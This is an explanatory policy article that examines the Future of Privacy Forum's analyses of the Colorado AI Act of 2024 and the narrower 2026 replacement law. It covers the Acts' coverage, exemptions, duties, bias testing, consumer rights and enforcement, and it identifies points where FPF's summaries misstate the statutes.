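# The Future of Privacy Forum's Analyses of the Colorado AI Act

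## The Colorado law and the Future of Privacy Forum

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (the "2024 Act"), was the first law in the United States to regulate, across many industries, how businesses use artificial intelligence to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. In 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a lighter law, Senate Bill 26-189 (the "2026 Act"), which starts on 1 January 2027.

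The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, explained the 2024 Act to the public in a short announcement with a two-page fact sheet in May 2024, a twelve-page policy brief in July, and a blog post presenting the brief. Law firms and legal blogs also summarised the Act, but FPF's account carried extra weight because the law came partly from a group of state legislators that FPF had convened. The Colorado legislature also posted the brief, *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) by Rice, Lamont and Francis, on its website.

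### What FPF is

FPF is a nonprofit with corporate members. In *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a set of slides for state legislators, it counted more than 220 member companies among its supporters, along with more than 55 academics, more than 20 advocates and civil society groups, and five foundations. The slides describe its outlook as optimistic about technology and data "if the right laws, policies, and rules are in place."

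Most of FPF's money comes from business. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, put the private-sector share at "over 90%" in a February 2025 statement, which FPF added to an earlier release on its work with legislators (Future of Privacy Forum (2024)). The figure is FPF's own and is not broken down by company. Polonetsky was answering critics of state AI laws, who had pointed to FPF's government grants. He wrote that those grants paid for other work and that FPF had neither sought nor received grant support for its work on state legislation. When the Colorado law's replacement came in 2026, FPF prepared a comparison chart with "key takeaways for FPF members" (Future of Privacy Forum (2026)), so it plainly regarded the Colorado law as relevant to its members.

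FPF says on its page about the legislators' group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, that it "typically does not endorse specific legislative proposals or models".

FPF's US legislation team wrote the analyses. Tatiana Rice, the team's deputy director, wrote the fact sheet alone and the brief with Keir Lamont, the director, and Jordan Francis, a policy counsel. Rice was also FPF's contact for outside experts who wanted to present to the legislators' group, so she knew the thinking behind the law better than most commentators, but this also means the brief is not quite an outsider's review.

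### How the law came about

In the summer of 2023, a bipartisan group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states began meeting to learn about AI and coordinate their approaches, so that companies would not face different rules in every state. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, led the group, and FPF facilitated it. According to the legal blog Byte Back, which gives the fullest account of the bill's origins, the group met seven times and heard from AI experts in many fields. It later took the name Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and grew to more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, served on its steering committee. FPF stopped coordinating the group in February 2025.

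It is hard to establish how much of the Colorado law came out of those meetings. FPF said that lawmakers set the agenda for the later, larger group and that some sessions were open only to lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not share details of what anyone had said, even with other FPF staff. The group did not aim to advance particular bills, but its members were free to file their own.

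After the 2023 meetings, Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated their drafting and circulated a first version to interested parties before either state's 2024 session opened. Maroney filed Connecticut Senate Bill 2 in early February and revised it several times. Rodriguez filed Senate Bill 205 in Colorado on 10 April. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* called the two bills identical. Byte Back reported more precisely that the Colorado bill largely followed the Connecticut text as it then stood but had some terms of its own, including one that let the attorney general make rules.

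Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, gave a less flattering account of the bill's origins, telling The Colorado Sun (2024) that it "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech ...". Workday, which sells human resources software, told the Sun that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Since the Colorado text came from Connecticut, this does not rule out Workday's influence on it. The two accounts are compatible, because legislators can learn about a subject from one source and borrow language from another. In neither account did FPF draft the text, and FPF claims only that the working group was among the efforts that "informed" the law.

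The bill then moved fast. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record, shows how narrow its support was at the start and how it widened:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Introduced in the Senate | |
| 24 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 3–2 |
| 3 May | Senate, third reading | 23–11 |
| 8 May | House, third reading | 41–22 |
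| 8 May | Senate, final passage with the House's amendments | 28–7 |
| 17 May | Governor's signature | |

As the bill moved through the legislature, the sponsors dropped a section on general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. They also removed criminal justice remedies and "an essential good or service" from the list of decisions the bill covered. "Is this bill everything I wanted? No," Rodriguez told the Senate on 3 May, according to TSS Colorado.

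By then Rodriguez was nearly alone. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate on 24 April but never reached a House vote, because Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. That left only Colorado to pursue the plan for the two states to set a common pattern. The Polis administration and others urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead, but he refused. Colorado's attorney general's office had the opposite concern from the governor's and testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails.

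Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill nonetheless, but he already wanted changes to the statute that FPF set out to explain in 2024. In his letter to lawmakers, he called the bill a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he signed "with reservations" and asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. The start date was then almost two years off, and he had told reporters earlier that month that the delay made him comfortable with the measure. A companion bill, HB 24-1468, assigned a legislative task force to study the issues further.

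### The three texts of 2024

FPF's three-paragraph announcement, *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports the signing, credits Rodriguez, Maroney and the working group, and links to the fact sheet. It warmly describes "extensive stakeholder engagement" and amendments that helped produce a framework able to support "both functionality and consumer protection".

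The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed" in a letter to Polis on the eve of the signing, which The Colorado Sun quoted. It complained that companies had been given hardly any chance to try out the bill's provisions and comment on them. This account and FPF's are both partly right. Much of the consultation took place in the multistate group and around the Connecticut bill, over most of a year, and companies that followed those talks were able to give their views. The Colorado legislature itself had the bill for only four weeks, so a local firm that first heard of it in April would not have experienced the engagement FPF described.

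Rice's fact sheet, the *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (2024), is a reference card for people who have to comply with the law. It sets out the key terms, lists the duties of each kind of business beside the rights of consumers, and ends with enforcement and defences. Nearly every item has a section number, and there is no commentary. The section numbers follow the bill, which placed the new provisions in sections 6-1-1601 to 6-1-1606 of Colorado's statutes. The July brief uses 6-1-1701 onwards, and the 2026 Act repeals and re-enacts the law under that later numbering, so readers tracing a citation from the fact sheet have to add 100 to the final number.

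The brief is the most substantial of the three works. Its eight parts run from the law's scope, through the duties of businesses and the rights of individuals, to exemptions and enforcement. Nearly all of them summarise the provisions, mostly by restating the statute, and then list "Observations". In these, Rice and colleagues compare Colorado's choices with those of Connecticut, California, Utah, Minnesota and New York City, report objections from industry and civil society, and point out questions the wording leaves open. They note that the attorney general's rules or the new task force might still change the law.

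FPF wrote the blog post *A First for AI* for a wider audience. It condenses the brief to five points and states some of the open questions more bluntly. For example, the law gave people the right to have a human review an unfavourable decision only where review was "technically feasible", and FPF asks whether a business could cite expense or a shortage of staff as a reason to refuse. FPF also wrote that, given the governor's concerns, "we may expect to see changes" to the law's scope, substance and division of responsibility. All three changed two years later.

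### Developer, deployer and consequential decision

Most of the 2024 Act depends on a few terms. Suppose a supermarket chain in Denver buys software that scores job applications, and its managers interview only the people with high scores. The company that built the software is the *developer*, a business that makes an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. The supermarket is the *deployer*, the business that uses the system on people. Turning an applicant away is a *consequential decision* because it significantly affects someone's access to a job. Software that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in making it, is a *high-risk AI system*. Equally sophisticated software that predicts how much milk the supermarket should order would not be high-risk, because it doesn't affect anyone's access to a job or housing.

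The law applied to each business only if it operated in Colorado, and one business could hold both roles. If the supermarket altered the scoring software enough to create a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would take on a developer's duties as well.

A decision could be consequential in eight fields: employment, education, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It also had to have a significant enough effect, which FPF words slightly differently from the statute. FPF's fact sheet and brief both refer to a "material, legal" or similarly significant effect, but the enacted text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), has no comma after "material". The comma would make any material effect enough, while the statute's wording requires a material *legal* effect or something of similar significance.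 A refused job or mortgage would probably pass either test, but a modest change in the terms of a loan might pass only FPF's version. No court ruled on the wording because the Act never came into force.

The 2026 Act keeps all three terms but redefines them around a different technology. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "covered ADMT" instead of high-risk AI systems. Covered ADMT is automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision.

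### From signing to replacement

The 2024 Act was due to start on 1 February 2026. In 2025, after talks on amending it failed, the legislature delayed the start to 30 June 2026, a date that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler also gives. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026, following a draft from a working group that Polis had convened, and the legislature passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* places the signing on a Thursday, which matches that date. Future of Privacy Forum's post on the new law, *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, wrongly gives 15 May. The 2026 Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although a few provisions,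 mainly on rulemaking, took effect at once. That start date still stood on 20 November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) described the 2024 Act as "never implemented" in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's association IAPP.

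## Who the law covered and what businesses had to do

### The two-step test

The 2024 Act's main duties applied only if the software made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. Rice and colleagues explain that a substantial factor was something an AI system generated that helped in making the decision and could alter the outcome, even if it did not. If the managers of the Denver supermarket read every job application themselves but also looked at the software's score, the score would probably still have been a substantial factor, because it could have changed their minds.

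The brief omits the law's clarification that a "substantial factor" included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that a business used as a basis for its decision. Hiring software that only recommended candidates to a human manager was therefore covered.

The law excluded two kinds of system, those meant for a narrow procedural task and those meant to detect patterns in past decisions. The brief omits a condition on the second kind, which could not be intended to replace or influence a finished human assessment without sufficient human review. For example, the exclusion could cover software that a bank used to check whether its loan officers were consistent, but not if the software was meant to overrule their decisions without that review.

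The Act also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, anti-virus software, video games and some chatbots. Rice and colleagues write that critics might find this list redundant. The wording does make it redundant, because no exclusion applied to a technology that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a technology that did neither was already not high-risk. Rice and colleagues suggest that the sponsor included the list to be clear and to win support, having seen California's privacy agency criticised for drafting its rules on automated decisions too broadly.

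They also suggest that the chatbot exclusion might encourage good conduct, since it required a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content. This seems too hopeful, because a chatbot's role in consequential decisions determined whether the high-risk rules covered it, with or without a policy.

According to the brief, the Act had no minimum size for the businesses it covered. State privacy laws usually apply only above a certain revenue or volume of data. California's, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, applies to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A ten-person letting agency in Boulder might be below all three thresholds, but the Colorado law would have covered it if it used AI to screen tenants.

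### Exemptions

Small deployers got partial relief, but FPF's texts differ on who qualified. The brief gives the limit as "fewer than fifty full-time employees". Rice's fact sheet puts it at "50 or fewer", and Rice repeats that figure in the 2026 comparison chart, *SB 189*. The statute sets the limit at "fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees", so the brief has the right number and a firm with exactly fifty would not have qualified.

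All three texts omit the word "equivalent", which could matter more. Full-time equivalents include part-time staff, counted by their combined hours. A restaurant group with only 30 full-time workers would have missed the exemption if it also had 50 half-time workers, because together they make 55 full-time equivalents.

Besides meeting the size limit, the deployer could not train the system on its own data, which the brief mentions. The brief omits three other conditions. The deployer had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, any continued learning had to draw on other data, and the deployer had to give consumers any suitable impact assessment it received from the developer. A deployer that met all the conditions did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment or a public statement. It was also exempt from the annual review for discrimination, because the legislature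 put that review in the same subsection as the impact assessment. The duty of care, the notices to consumers and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general still applied.

Maroney had defended this exemption in the Connecticut Senate, arguing that small businesses have limited resources and often buy off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. Rice and colleagues contrast his reasoning with that of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in 2023 took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring. Rite Aid was far too large for Colorado's exemption, so the two approaches would not have conflicted in that case. Still, the FTC expected a business to check a ready-made product, while Colorado treated the use of one as a reason to require less. The brief also mentions a California bill, AB 2930, which would have excused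 a business from impact assessments only if it had fewer than 25 employees and its tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year. That test accounts for risk better, since a small lender with good software can turn away many people.

The health exemption was harder to interpret. It applied to organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when an AI system made a health-care recommendation that a provider had to act on and that was "not considered to be high risk". FPF thought this might encourage organisations to keep a doctor involved, but could not tell whether "high risk" meant the same here as in the Act's definition of a high-risk AI system. If it did, the exemption made very little difference, because nearly all the duties applied only to systems within that definition. If it meant something else, the Act did not define it. The fact sheet simply lists use "as a HIPAA-covered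 entity" among the exemptions, which makes the exemption look much wider than it was.

Insurers counted as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms. The test for banks and credit unions was stricter. Their regulators had to examine them under published rules for high-risk AI that were at least as demanding as the Act. Those rules also had to require regular audits for compliance with anti-discrimination law and require steps to mitigate discrimination, two conditions that the brief leaves out. Systems were exempt if a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, had approved them or if they met equivalent federal standards.

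Other exceptions covered activities such as complying with other laws, preventing fraud and doing research in the public interest. Most resembled exceptions in Colorado's privacy law. The exception for testing before release, which did not cover tests under real-world conditions, was closer to one in the European Union's AI Act. Businesses could also withhold trade secrets from the disclosures the Act required. Rice and colleagues note that trade secret exceptions are common in state privacy laws but that civil society groups strongly opposed this one as a possible loophole. A business that relied on a sector or activity exemption had to prove that it qualified.

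### What developers owed

Besides the duty of care, developers owed deployers a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses. They also had to supply documentation, which the brief sorts into four kinds:

- information the deployer needed to comply, such as a summary of the training data and the system's purpose and limitations;
- an account of how the developer had tested the system, examined its data for bias and reduced the risk of discrimination;
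- anything else the deployer reasonably needed to understand the outputs and monitor the system;
- material for the deployer's impact assessment, such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of an AI model.

A developer that used its own system did not have to produce this documentation unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer.

The developer had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If its own testing showed that a system had caused, or had probably caused, discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report that this had happened, the developer had to warn the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days.

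FPF compares deployers and developers to the *controllers* and *processors* of privacy law. Controllers decide why and how to use personal data, and processors handle the data for them. Deployers resemble controllers because they deal with the public and decide how to use the system, so they carry more of the duties. The comparison helps explain the Act's structure, but a processor follows the controller's instructions, whereas an AI developer designs the product and usually knows far more about it than the customer does. This is why so much of the Act concerned getting information from developers to deployers.

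The sharpest dispute over developers concerned their duty to report discrimination. Colorado required developers to alert the attorney general, which Connecticut's bill would not have done. Industry pushed back hard, arguing that a developer is poorly placed to discover discrimination by its customers. For example, a firm that sells hiring software may never see whom its customers interview. Rice and colleagues add that it may be hard to tell bias against one person from an illegal pattern affecting a whole group, but they also note that a developer could defend itself by curing a violation and following a recognised risk framework.

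The statute answers industry better than that defence does, because it did not require developers to monitor their customers. Developers had to report a problem only if their own testing revealed it or a deployer told them about it. The definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "an individual or group of individuals", so a single unlawful case seems to have been enough to trigger this duty. The real weakness was that deployers had to report discrimination to the attorney general but not to the developer. The state could therefore know about a fault in a product while its developer did not, and other customers would keep using the product without a warning.

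### What deployers owed

A deployer had to run a risk management programme that named the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the systems it used, the sensitivity of its data and a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One programme could cover several systems. Colorado's attorney general could approve other frameworks, and FPF thought the attorney general might therefore become a leading national voice on AI standards.

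The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each system, or for a group of comparable systems, then repeat it every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. To the extent that the deployer reasonably knew the facts, the assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against it;
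- the categories of data going in, the outputs, and any data used to customise the system;
- the metrics used to evaluate performance, and known limitations;
- how the deployer told people about the system;
- how it monitored the system after deployment.

After a modification, the deployer also had to state whether it had used the system as the developer intended. The deployer could use an assessment completed for another law if it was reasonably similar. It had to keep its assessments for three years after it last deployed the system.

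Besides giving individuals the required notices, the deployer had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. It also had to summarise on its website the high-risk systems it used and how it managed their risks, and describe in detail the information it collected.

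### How to measure bias

The Act required deployers to look for discrimination but did not specify how to measure it. New York City's earlier Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75.

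FPF reports that critics of the New York law said it imposed undeveloped standards or unsuitable metrics. Colorado avoided that problem by letting deployers choose their own tests, as long as they ran and documented them. FPF also reports that civil society advocates objected that this gave businesses too much room to declare their own systems fair.

There are good reasons not to fix one metric in law. The ratio in the example does not show whether the tool judges qualified women as accurately as qualified men, and a tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. But that difference also supports the advocates' concern, because a business free to choose could pick the measure that made its tool look better. Outsiders would have struggled to notice, because the Act did not generally require deployers to publish their impact assessments. The attorney general could demand them, but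 the public saw only the website summary. Customers of exempt small businesses might have seen more, since those businesses had to pass on any suitable assessment from the developer.

The 2026 Act ended the argument in Colorado by removing the requirement to assess bias. The law firm ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) nonetheless advises companies to keep auditing for bias, because people can still sue them under existing anti-discrimination law.

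### What the 2026 Act changed

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new law removed the old one's governance requirements and kept a narrower set of disclosures. The enacted text confirms this:

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, bias testing, material for impact assessments | Uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for use and human review |
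| Public statement on managing risk | Developers and deployers | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | None |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | None |
| Records | Deployers keep impact assessments for three years after final deployment | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years |

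FPF slightly understates developers' remaining duties by describing their disclosure as a "general statement". The Colorado General Assembly required that statement, the other items in the table, and whatever the deployer needs for its own notices. Developers must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time, a duty missing from Rice's chart. These duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured or licensed the product for consequential decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) also indicates this limit in its account of who counts as a developer.

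FPF notes that the small-deployer exemption is also gone. It had excused small firms from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement, which no business has to produce now. A small firm's main new burden is keeping records.

Health organisations have a broader exemption that no longer uses the phrase "high risk", which removes the doubt FPF raised in 2024. It does not cover their employment decisions, and they must still give patients a general notice and some disclosures about financial assistance. Insurers keep their exemption for insurance but not for employment. Banks have lost their exemption, but lenders can use the notices they already send under federal credit law if those notices also meet Colorado's requirements. FPF mentions the loss of exemptions for "entities subject to federal standards or contracts" without naming banks. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its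 Landmark AI Law* states that the change brings many additional entities into the law.

FPF concludes that the 2026 Act is narrower in scope than the 2024 Act in some respects and broader in others. One reason it gives for thinking that the new law covers fewer technologies is that a system must now process personal data. In practice this probably excludes very little, because it is hard to decide on someone's loan or job application without using data about that person. The definition of the technology may even be broader in another respect. The 2024 Act covered systems that *infer* how to produce an output, while the 2026 Act covers technology that "uses computation", which could include a simple scoring formula with no AI in it.

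FPF's other reason is the new test of influence. An output must now "materially influence" a decision, so it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Rice's chart includes only the first half of this definition, but the second half is the main change. Under the 2024 Act it was enough that the supermarket's score *could* have changed the result, but now it must actually have changed it. ZwillGen calls the new standard "somewhat narrower". The law firm Wilson Sonsini is less sure that it limits anything, because the definition counts ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that the threshold was far lower than California's, under which a tool must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. This is compatible with FPF's view, since the new test can be stricter than Colorado's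 old one and still looser than California's.

The attorney general's rules could decide how much the new wording matters. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. An interim draft from earlier that month would presume material influence whenever an output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". A business could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its staff had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. He also asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover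 fixed "if-then" rules, which suggests that business does not think the wording settles the point. If the presumption survives, a supermarket whose managers agree with the software will have to show that they reached their decisions independently, and much of the narrowing FPF described will depend on the supermarket's records.

FPF also thought the range of decisions might be broader, because a decision now only has to "relate to" a covered field and because the definition mentions delay and alteration. The first reason is sound, although the new Act excludes low-stakes and routine decisions. The second is weaker because delay and alteration appear only in the part about prices and other terms, where they describe how serious the effect must be. FPF also says the 2024 Act would have covered advertising under decisions about "access to" the listed fields, but that phrase is not in the 2024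 definition. The new Act more clearly expands who is protected. The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents, while the new one also protects people elsewhere whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado.

### Legal services and hiring

FPF made two further claims about scope that affect whole groups of businesses. The first, in both Rice's chart and the later post, is that the two laws cover the same fields. This is wrong, because the 2024 Act listed eight fields and the 2026 Act dropped legal services, as ZwillGen points out. The chart includes legal services in its column for the new bill. It links to the bill as introduced, published by the Colorado General Assembly, which already left them out, so a late amendment does not explain the mistake. A law firm that uses software to decide which clients to accept therefore has no duties under the new law for that decision, although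 a reader of FPF's chart would think it did. The new law also replaces "housing" with the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado.

FPF also claims that the new law covers hiring but no other employment decisions. It describes this as a likely compromise that protects applicants without requiring companies to apply the law to the software they use to manage existing staff. The law's wording gives this reading some support, because it covers "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and a promotion or dismissal doesn't create such a relationship.

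But other parts of the Act suggest that it also covers decisions about current employees. Its definition of a consumer includes "an employee" as well as a job applicant. Consequential decisions include those about compensation, and adverse outcomes include decisions that terminate or reduce what a person has. These terms apply to every field the Act covers, so they do not settle the question on their own, but together they fit a law that covers pay cuts and dismissals better than one limited to hiring. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins likewise reads the Act's notices and rights as applying to both employees and applicants.

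The drafting history also weakens FPF's reading. The draft from the governor's working group (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026) defined employment using the meanings of "employee" and "employer" in state labour law, and did not limit it to hiring. The legislature's phrase about an employer-employee relationship may likewise have been meant to separate employees from independent contractors. FPF's reading remains possible, but it is the weaker one, and an employer that relied on it might not notify workers whom its software had helped to dismiss.

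## Discrimination, individual rights and enforcement by the attorney general

### A duty of care

The 2024 Act required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but it did not ban such discrimination. Rice and colleagues concluded that the Act probably did not impose strict liability, under which a business is responsible for a harm however careful it was. They expected enforcers to apply a proportionality test instead, weighing the circumstances and industry standards.

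The Future of Privacy Forum's analyses contrast the Colorado AI Act, which did not ban algorithmic discrimination outright, with two bills that would have, California's AB 2930 of 2024 and a 2021 District of Columbia bill. Neither bill became law. Suppose a lender tested its scoring software thoroughly, but the software still unlawfully disfavoured Black applicants. Under a ban, the lender would have broken the law, whereas in Colorado that would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care.

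The statute supports the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) reading, but only for the duty of care. A deployer that failed to send a required notice violated the Act no matter how carefully it had tested its software. In 2026 FPF compared the duty-of-care standard to negligence, the usual basis for accident claims. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a negligence claim requires an injured person. Colorado's duty concerned risks, so the attorney general could apparently have acted against a careless business before anyone suffered discrimination.

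The brief also describes both developers and deployers as responsible for risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", but the Colorado General Assembly limited only the developer's duty to those uses. A deployer that used a marketing tool to choose tenants would still have owed them reasonable care.

### Disparate impact

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Rice and colleagues read this as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. For example, hiring software that favours people who live near the workplace could reject most applicants from one ethnic group without anyone intending it.

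The analyses also suggest that the word "unlawful" shows the sponsor wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI, not extend it. If so, an unequal effect counted as algorithmic discrimination only if another law already prohibited it. Employment law generally allows an employer to defend a test with unequal effects by showing that the job requires it, so a gap in selection rates would not by itself have proved such discrimination.

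Polis still thought the definition went too far. According to the brief, he urged lawmakers in his signing statement to reexamine the law so that it focused mainly on intentional discrimination. FPF reports that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates disagreed and considered disparate impact a necessary part of preventing discrimination by AI. Their argument is stronger for software, because a model can disadvantage a group through postcodes or gaps in employment, and there may be no intent to prove.

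The federal government has since withdrawn the support that FPF cited. The brief links to an article about guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). Workers could still sue, because Congress had written disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991 and an executive order could not repeal it.

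### Notice, reasons, correction and appeal

Before using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about someone, a deployer had to tell the person. It also had to give its contact details, describe the system in plain language, and explain the system's purpose and the nature of the decision. If the person had a right under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling, the deployer had to mention it. FPF notes that about 15 state privacy laws contained this opt-out, and that Rodriguez had also been a main sponsor of Colorado's.

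The brief leaves out the rules on how to deliver the notice. The deployer normally had to send it directly to the person, in a format accessible to people with disabilities and in every language the deployer ordinarily used for contracts and other consumer information.

If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to state the principal reasons for it. The statement had to explain how and to what degree the system had contributed to the decision, what type of data it had used and where the data came from. The person could then correct any inaccurate personal data and appeal.

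Rice and colleagues compare these rights with those in Minnesota's new privacy law, which let people contest important profiling decisions and learn what they could do to get a different result. Colorado required a human to reconsider the decision only if human review was "technically feasible", while Minnesota did not expressly require it at all. FPF traces the phrase to a 2023 California bill, AB 331, which applied it to requests for an alternative selection process. FPF expected businesses and others to ask the attorney general to define the phrase.

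The ordinary meaning of "technically feasible" suggests that a business could not have refused a human review because of cost or a shortage of staff. A manager can technically read a job application even if doing so is expensive. The phrase might have excused a deployer if no person could reconstruct how its system made decisions, but even then a person could often have made a new decision.

The Act also made an exception where an appeal was not in the person's best interest, such as when delay might endanger their life. FPF treats this and technical feasibility as two exceptions to human review, but they seem to have had different effects. If human review was not technically feasible, the person could still appeal, perhaps to another automated system. The best-interest exception seems to have removed the appeal altogether, because it refers to "the opportunity for appeal".

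A separate provision required businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. FPF says it applied to any entity with a consumer-facing system, but this may be too broad, because the duty fell on "a deployer or other developer" and a deployer was by definition a user of *high-risk* AI. A shop that merely bought a customer service chatbot might have been neither. The 2026 Act drops this provision, but a separate chatbot law that also starts on 1 January 2027 requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are dealing with AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

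### How enforcement would have worked

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act. A rejected tenant could complain to the attorney general's office but could not sue under the Act. The attorney general could demand documentation from a business, which had up to 90 days to respond, and then bring a case under the state's consumer protection law.

In a case about the duty of care, the court would presume that a business had used reasonable care if it had met the Act's other requirements and any rules. The attorney general could rebut this presumption, perhaps by proving that managers had ignored test results that revealed a serious bias. Read literally, the presumption was circular, because a business had to comply with the whole section to qualify for it, and the section included the duty of care. FPF does not mention this problem. A court would probably have read the condition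 as referring only to the section's other duties.

A business that had broken the Act could still use an affirmative defence. It had to prove two things:

- It had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review.
- It otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

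A business that learned of its violation only from the attorney general would therefore have struggled to use the defence. FPF also makes the framework condition look easier to meet than it was. The brief and Rice's later chart list the NIST framework as sufficient, but the statute required compliance with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company could instead comply with another recognised framework at least as demanding as the Act, or with one that the attorney general had approved. A company that followed FPF's summary and adopted only NIST's framework might have had no defence.

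The attorney general could make rules on most of this, including the notices, the presumption and the defence, but did not have to.

### Overlap with civil rights law

Rice and colleagues end the brief with questions they thought only amendments, rules or litigation might settle. They ask whether the attorney general could bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, one under the Act and one under civil rights law, and whether this would raise "double jeopardy concerns".

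Double jeopardy is mostly a misplaced concern because the Act was a civil law. The constitutional rule prevents the state from prosecuting or punishing someone twice for the same crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that civil penalties do not normally trigger it. The two claims also would not have been identical, contrary to FPF's assumption, because one concerned how careful the business had been and the other whether it had discriminated.

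Claim preclusion is a more realistic concern. This rule of civil procedure generally stops a party from suing again over the same events after a final judgment, so it would have given the attorney general a reason to bring both claims together. A court might also have had to make sure that a business did not pay twice for the same loss.

FPF also asks whether people could use information disclosed under the Act to pursue their existing civil rights. The Act did not prevent this and expressly preserved existing claims and remedies. A rejected applicant could have shown a court the employer's statement of reasons. Getting the employer's impact assessment would have been harder, since the Act exempted documents given to the attorney general from public records requests. The applicant would probably have had to sue and then ask the court to order the employer to produce the assessment.

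The brief's last question is whether a business sued under civil rights law could cite its compliance with the Act as a defence. The statute largely ruled this out, because the presumption and the affirmative defence applied "only to an enforcement action brought by the attorney general". A business could still have offered its tests and assessments as evidence, as FPF recognised in 2026, but they would not have given it automatic protection. This limit also weakens the civil society complaint, reported by FPF, that the Act might dilute existing rights.

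### Rights under the 2026 Act

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the new law as keeping the rights to explanation, correction and appeal but limiting them to adverse decisions. This is misleading because the 2024 Act already had that limit. The same claim appears in Rice's chart, even though the chart's column on the 2024 Act lists all three rights under "Adverse Decision Rights".

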